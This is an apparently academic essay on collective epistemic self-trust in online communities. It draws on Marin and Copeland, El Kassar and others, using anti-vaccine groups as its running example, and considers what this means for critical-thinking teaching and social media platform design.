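El Kassar (2022), in *First Steps in an Epistemology of Collective Intellectual Self-Trust*, explains what members can gain from one another. In one of her examples, the writer Cassandra Byer Harvin tells a white woman that she is writing about raising Black sons, and the woman asks how that differs from raising white sons. Another Black parent would understand at once what was wrong with the question, without Harvin having to explain it. When members share an understanding like this, they can rely on one another's perceptions, and the group can come to trust its own judgement.

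The same support can strengthen mistaken beliefs. El Kassar describes Querdenken, a German and Austrian movement that disputed the reality of COVID-19. Its members trusted the group so firmly that they saw everyone outside it as deceived. Jones mentions the incel, a man who blames women for his lack of sexual relationships. He finds others online who endorse his misogyny, and he learns better ways to resist counter-evidence.

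For El Kassar, a group's trust in itself is warranted if it tends to lead to true beliefs and other benefits, does not rest on falsehoods, and leaves room for dissent and correction. The discussion group fails this standard because its confidence rests on a false belief about the measles vaccine, no matter how freely its members argue. El Kassar's standard is the better guide to which groups deserve trust, but members can apply Marin and Copeland's before they know who is right about vaccines.

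Jones looks at how a group arrives at its shared view. When a few guru-like figures decide that view, as in some alternative health communities, the group does only modestly better than the gurus would alone, because other members' experience counts only if the gurus accept it. A group is likely to do better if it gives more weight to members with relevant expertise and allows criticism from different perspectives.

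Groups can also examine their own methods. Jones gives the example of a university committee working on justice for First Nation staff and students. After listening to its First Nation members, the committee changed its membership and the way it weighed people's contributions. Marin and Copeland hope for this kind of self-examination, although a small committee with a clear task can manage it more easily than a Facebook group.

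### Equal members and expert members

Marin and Copeland want members to treat one another as "epistemic agents of equal worth", whether they are experts or amateurs. This would be a bad rule if it meant that every opinion counted equally, because in a parents' group with one paediatrician, ten confident guesses about side effects should not outweigh what she knows.

But people can have equal worth without having equal authority. The other parents can ask the paediatrician for her reasons and expect an answer they can understand, while giving her opinion more weight on vaccines than on school lunches. Doctors who use motivational interviewing do something similar when they share what they know and leave the decision to the patient. This also fits Marin and Copeland's view that people with self-trust know when to follow others.

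It is harder to agree on who the experts are. Members of the follower group would say that they already defer to one, since Ruth used to be a nurse. Jones would advise them to check whether anyone may criticise her and who may join. But Jones also thinks that a group can ignore people who lack the relevant expertise or do not share its goals, as a feminist community can ignore sexist views. Ruth could give the same reason for keeping doctors out. To see what is wrong with that reason, her followers would need some idea, independent of Ruth, of who understands vaccines.

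## Consequences for teaching and for platform design

Marin and Copeland give little practical advice. They write that people need formative relationships as well as guidelines to become critical thinkers, and that platforms bypass users' agency when they flag or delete posts. They hope their framework "may ground rules" for recognising and creating better online communities, but they don't write those rules or offer a curriculum or platform design. Anyone who wants more specific advice has to infer it from their account and test it separately.

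Marin and Copeland question European education policy's assumption that students who have learned to be critical offline will apply the same skills online. In their view, critical thinking on social media may need different virtues, and nobody has yet made clear how a user who thinks critically should behave there.

### What short lessons achieve

Marin and Copeland see some promise in brief training. They cite a 2019 study by Lauren Lutzke and colleagues, who tested whether priming people to think critically would help them recognise fake news about climate change on Facebook. They reported that these simple interventions limited the influence of the fake news. Marin and Copeland conclude that adults can still learn to be critical if they didn't learn it at school.

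The study fits Marin and Copeland's argument less well than they suggest, because a prompt doesn't involve a relationship. If prompts work, guidelines do some good by themselves. Marin and Copeland could reply that a prompt only gets people to use the standards they already have, and those standards may be bad.

Newer research gives more reason for caution. In *The Effectiveness of an Educational Intervention on Countering Disinformation*, Gross and Balaban (2025) randomly assigned 127 people aged 18 to 23 at a European university to either a 15-minute lecture on disinformation and social media, adapted from European Commission guidelines for teachers, or a talk on an unrelated subject. Before the session and again a week later, participants rated their own social media literacy and how likely they would be to share several Instagram posts, most of them false.

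The 82 people who heard the lecture rated their literacy higher afterwards and believed less in conspiracy theories, while the 45 in the other group showed no significant change in either. But the lecture did not significantly change people's intentions to share the false posts. Gross and Balaban tested each group's change separately instead of comparing the two changes, so it is less certain that the lecture caused the improvements.

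The literacy questionnaire relied on people's own judgment of whether they could tell true information from false, and did not test their ability. Gross and Balaban acknowledge this and warn that confidence without skill could lead people to neglect critical evaluation. In Marin and Copeland's terms, the lecture may have raised self-trust without making it more appropriate.

The lecture's effect depended on intellectual humility. Afterward, students with low or medium humility were more aware that algorithms shape what they see, but those with high humility were less aware. The questions were about whether platforms control what users see, so the humblest students' lower scores could simply mean that they understood less, rather than that they had discovered how little they knew.

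Park, Notley and colleagues (2026), in *Mistrust as a precondition for critical thinking and media literacy*, measured both confidence and skill. In two linked online surveys with 2,115 responses, they asked people how well they thought they could verify information and then had them judge four posts and articles. Mistrust was the strongest predictor of confidence, while reading news online was the strongest predictor of ability. Media literacy education at school was associated mainly with greater confidence, while online education was associated with both confidence and ability.

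This is roughly what we would expect if some people mistake suspicion for competence, as Marin and Copeland's newcomer does. But Park and colleagues found that mistrust was associated with ability too, so it would be wrong to teach students simply to trust more.

Marin and Copeland would have more trouble explaining another finding, that support from family, friends or community organisations was not significantly related to either confidence or ability. If people learn to judge through relationships, we would expect a link. Marin and Copeland could answer that support is not the same as critical engagement, since a relative who says which sites to avoid may never ask for a reason. Surveys like these also cannot show what causes what. Still, the finding suggests that having helpful people around is not enough.

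### Practising with other students

A teacher who accepted Marin and Copeland's account would spend less time presenting criteria for good sources and more time having students apply them together. Each student might read a post claiming that a vaccine harmed a child, decide whether the post is good evidence that the vaccine is dangerous, and write down how sure they are. A classmate would ask for their reasons and restate them fairly before objecting. After both had a chance to revise their answers, the teacher would explain what the medical evidence shows.

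This exercise is an inference. Students practise judging, and someone takes their judgement seriously, which is how self-trust develops according to McLeod and Sherwin. The teacher's explanation then gives them a chance to match their confidence to their competence. Without that explanation, two students who share a mistake might become surer of it.

Students could also examine standards of judgement, which lessons about spotting false claims can easily miss. They might take the anti-vaccine group's rule of rejecting any article linked to a company or institution, apply it to a mixed set of articles, and see how many sound ones it excludes.

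In *Feeling and thinking on social media*, which appeared online two months before the self-trust article, Steinert, Marin and Roeser (2022) argue that the mood of the class matters too. They say critical thinking can "sting" because it may threaten values that are part of a person's identity, so students need a friendly class where they can admit ignorance and make mistakes. The three recommend Socratic dialogue, in which the teacher asks questions until students notice the inconsistencies in their own ideas.

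If a teacher keeps asking questions until the class reaches the answer the teacher had in mind, students may learn to guess that answer. McLeod and Sherwin's work on patients helps to explain this risk. On vaccine safety, it would be more honest for the teacher to state the evidence openly and assess students on how they reason about it.

Students who do well in critical thinking classes can still fail to use their skills in everyday life, which researchers call the "transfer problem". Steinert and colleagues think this view puts too much of the blame on individuals, and would ask which features of a setting allow or prevent critical thinking. If they are right, a student could reason well in class and stop doing so in a hostile comment thread that evening. To find out whether peer exercises work, researchers would have to compare them with lectures on the same material, and test students'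 accuracy and confidence in the online groups they use.

### Platform warnings and other users' criticism

Marin and Copeland expect users to look for ways around rules imposed from above. They cite a 2019 study by Jonas Colliander as evidence that warnings from platforms are weak. In their summary, users ignored a platform's warning about fake news but were sensitive to critical comments from other users.

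Colliander found that other users' criticism did more than a platform disclaimer to lower people's opinion of a fake article and their intention to share it. Platform warnings can still help, since another experiment found that labels such as "Disputed" made false headlines seem somewhat less accurate.

Colliander was also studying conformity. People who saw comments supporting the fake article viewed it more favorably than people who saw critical comments. In an anti-vaccine group, where most comments support the false claim, the same tendency would make the claim more persuasive. The study is good evidence that users influence one another, but people who follow the comments may not be judging for themselves.

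Corrections from users may not need to be respectful to work. In an experiment with 610 participants, corrections on social media that pointed out an error and gave credible information reduced misperceptions whether the tone was rude, affirming or neutral. Marin and Copeland would expect tone to matter more for self-trust than for belief in a single claim, but we cannot tell from this experiment whether it does.

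A platform could therefore make it easier for users to correct one another without improving their self-trust much. To support self-trust as well, it might encourage people who post corrections to explain how they checked the claim, so that readers could try the method themselves.

### Designing for self-trust

*Building Epistemically Healthier Platforms* (Amico-Korby, Harrell and Danks, 2024) gives designers a more definite procedure than Marin and Copeland do. Designers first decide what kind of environment they are building and what it should help people learn or find out. They check that this purpose is acceptable, which rules out, for example, an environment whose function is to deceive its users on a massive scale. They then imagine an ideal environment for that purpose and its likely users, work out which design choices would bring their own environment closer to the ideal, and build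 and test the result.

Amico-Korby and colleagues recommend that platforms such as TikTok and YouTube change how they verify the people who make informational content and how they display the results. Someone searching for back pain exercises could then find out whether the person in a video is a physical therapist. This would help users decide whom to follow, which is part of self-trust as Marin and Copeland understand it.

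But verification also leaves part of the judging to the platform. Ruth, the former nurse who founded the hypothetical follower group, might truthfully qualify for a badge that made her seem more authoritative about vaccines than she is. In an echo chamber, a badge might even make members trust a doctor less.

Designers could also take Marin and Copeland's stay-or-leave test as the purpose of a discussion platform and follow the same steps. The table lists some features they might consider. Their effects are inferences from the idea of self-trust, not findings.

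| Feature | How it could help | How it could backfire |
|---|---|---|
| A request for a reason when sharing a post | Members practise judging claims | Members paste in the group's usual argument |
| Moderators who explain removals and hear appeals | Members have a say in the group's standards | A few persistent members control the appeals |
| Visible counts of likes | Newcomers see that others notice them | Members mistake popularity for competence |
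| Easy blocking | Members feel safe enough to speak | Members lose critics they need |
| Verified credentials | Members can choose whom to follow | Members stop asking experts for reasons |

Feedback is a particular difficulty. Marin and Vică (2024) argue in *Hic sunt leones* that the way large platforms work often leaves interactions incomplete. When the singer Adele posted a picture showing her weight loss, some people praised her and others attacked her. She could pick the comments she liked, while the angry commenters never found out whether they had overreacted.

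This adds to Marin and Copeland's account, because people cannot match their confidence to their competence if they never learn how well they did. Marin and Vică want designers to help users orient themselves in three respects: the information they encounter, the norms that apply, and what people mean by what they say. They also want users to be able to build their own institutions. Reddit's separate communities come closer to this than Instagram or Facebook, since they often post their rules at the top of the page, and moderators and members enforce them.

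However, Marin and Vică intend their principle to be neutral between communities' values, whereas Marin and Copeland favour communities that build self-trust. The follower group could have clear rules, including one against questioning Ruth. New members would know what was expected of them but still get no practice in judging for themselves.

Steinert and colleagues are less neutral and want platforms redesigned to support thoughtful deliberation, because current ones often reward hostility and leave users feeling too unsafe to criticise themselves. This helps explain why someone with enough self-trust might still avoid questioning their group. But Steinert and colleagues also define critical thinking as the practice of trying to align one's beliefs with the evidence by sound standards, which is more demanding than the stay-or-leave test.

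### Where communities meet

Marin and Copeland focus on relationships within a community, while Marin (2024), in *A Place of very Arduous interfaces*, looks at "epistemic interfaces", the points where knowledge passes from one community to another or to an outsider. An interface can be a person, an institution or a technology. For instance, a teacher acts as one when explaining to sceptical parents what the school teaches about evolution.

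Marin also gives the example of an untrained carer who notices that something is wrong with a patient. If medical staff ignore the carer because the report sounds naive, they lose useful information. They can instead translate the report into clinical terms and act on it, using what the carer knows without adopting the carer's standards of evidence.

Marin draws three tentative norms from such cases. Contact between communities should preserve people's epistemic agency, it should carry something of value from one community to the other, and there should always be some of it, so that no community is isolated. Marin says these norms need further work, probably including empirical research. There can also be too much contact, since large amounts of outside information may leave members unable to tell what is worth knowing.

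The carer example suggests how an outsider could help members of a closed group, although Marin does not present these ideas as an application of the self-trust article. When a father says that his son fell ill after a vaccination, a doctor can record the illness and look into it without accepting that the vaccine caused it. The father then sees that the doctor took his observation seriously and learns how doctors would check his explanation.

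In the 2024 article, Marin also warns outsiders against treating critical thinking as good in every community. In a theology seminar, Marin suggests, success may consist less in critical thinking than in accepting dogma and interpreting it skilfully. This is hard to reconcile with Marin and Copeland's earlier view that a community is epistemically virtuous only if its members engage critically with one another.

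One way to reconcile the two is to apply the stay-or-leave test only to movement between communities. The seminar could then teach obedience to dogma as long as its students had enough self-trust, perhaps from elsewhere, to choose whether to stay. But this would drop the requirement that every community itself cultivate critical engagement, and the follower group might pass the test if its members had learned to trust their judgement at work or at home.

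Marin briefly mentions ChatGPT as another interface. It affects the epistemic agency of people who rely on it to build their knowledge, even though they don't know where its information comes from and have no say in its standards. In 2024, Marin called it unreliable because it did not give its sources or indicate when it was making things up. The point about sources is now dated, since ChatGPT can search the web and link to pages. But links don't show users how the system selected and combined what it found, or give them more say in its standards.

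### Choosing after the group has changed you

*Becoming oneself online* (Marin, 2025) is about how people's identities change through long use of social media. Marin argues that people need some resistance from their surroundings to develop, but not so much that they cannot change. An environment that accepts any identity a person claims offers too little. Online, someone can find an audience that treats them as a famous writer or a seeker of truth, and can easily delete the comments of anyone who disagrees.

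A group that only praises its members is too loose in this sense. Marin suggests that designers build in moments when users notice the habits they have acquired, although designers usually try to make platforms as smooth to use as possible. A platform might, for example, show members once a year which sources they have stopped reading since joining a group. Marin also notes that people find it hard to escape an identity when others can confront them with their old posts, so a platform could let members mark posts as views they no longer hold.

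These slow changes also create a problem for the stay-or-leave test. Marin discusses the philosopher Laurie Ann Paul's argument that some experiences, such as becoming a parent, change the values a person would use to decide whether to have them. Following Havi Carel and Ian Kidd, Marin adds that many small experiences can together have a similar effect, often without anyone choosing it.

Suppose a parent joins the follower group for advice on sleep and, three years later, values loyalty to Ruth above almost everything else. When asked whether to stay, the parent thinks it over and confidently says yes. The choice may well express who the parent now is, but it relies on values that came from the group. Marin accepts that people can't step outside the self they have become, and therefore looks at whether their surroundings left them other ways to develop. On that view, an observer would need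 to know what happened during those three years, including whether the parent kept meeting people who disagreed with Ruth and whether the parent could have sided with them without losing every friend in the group.
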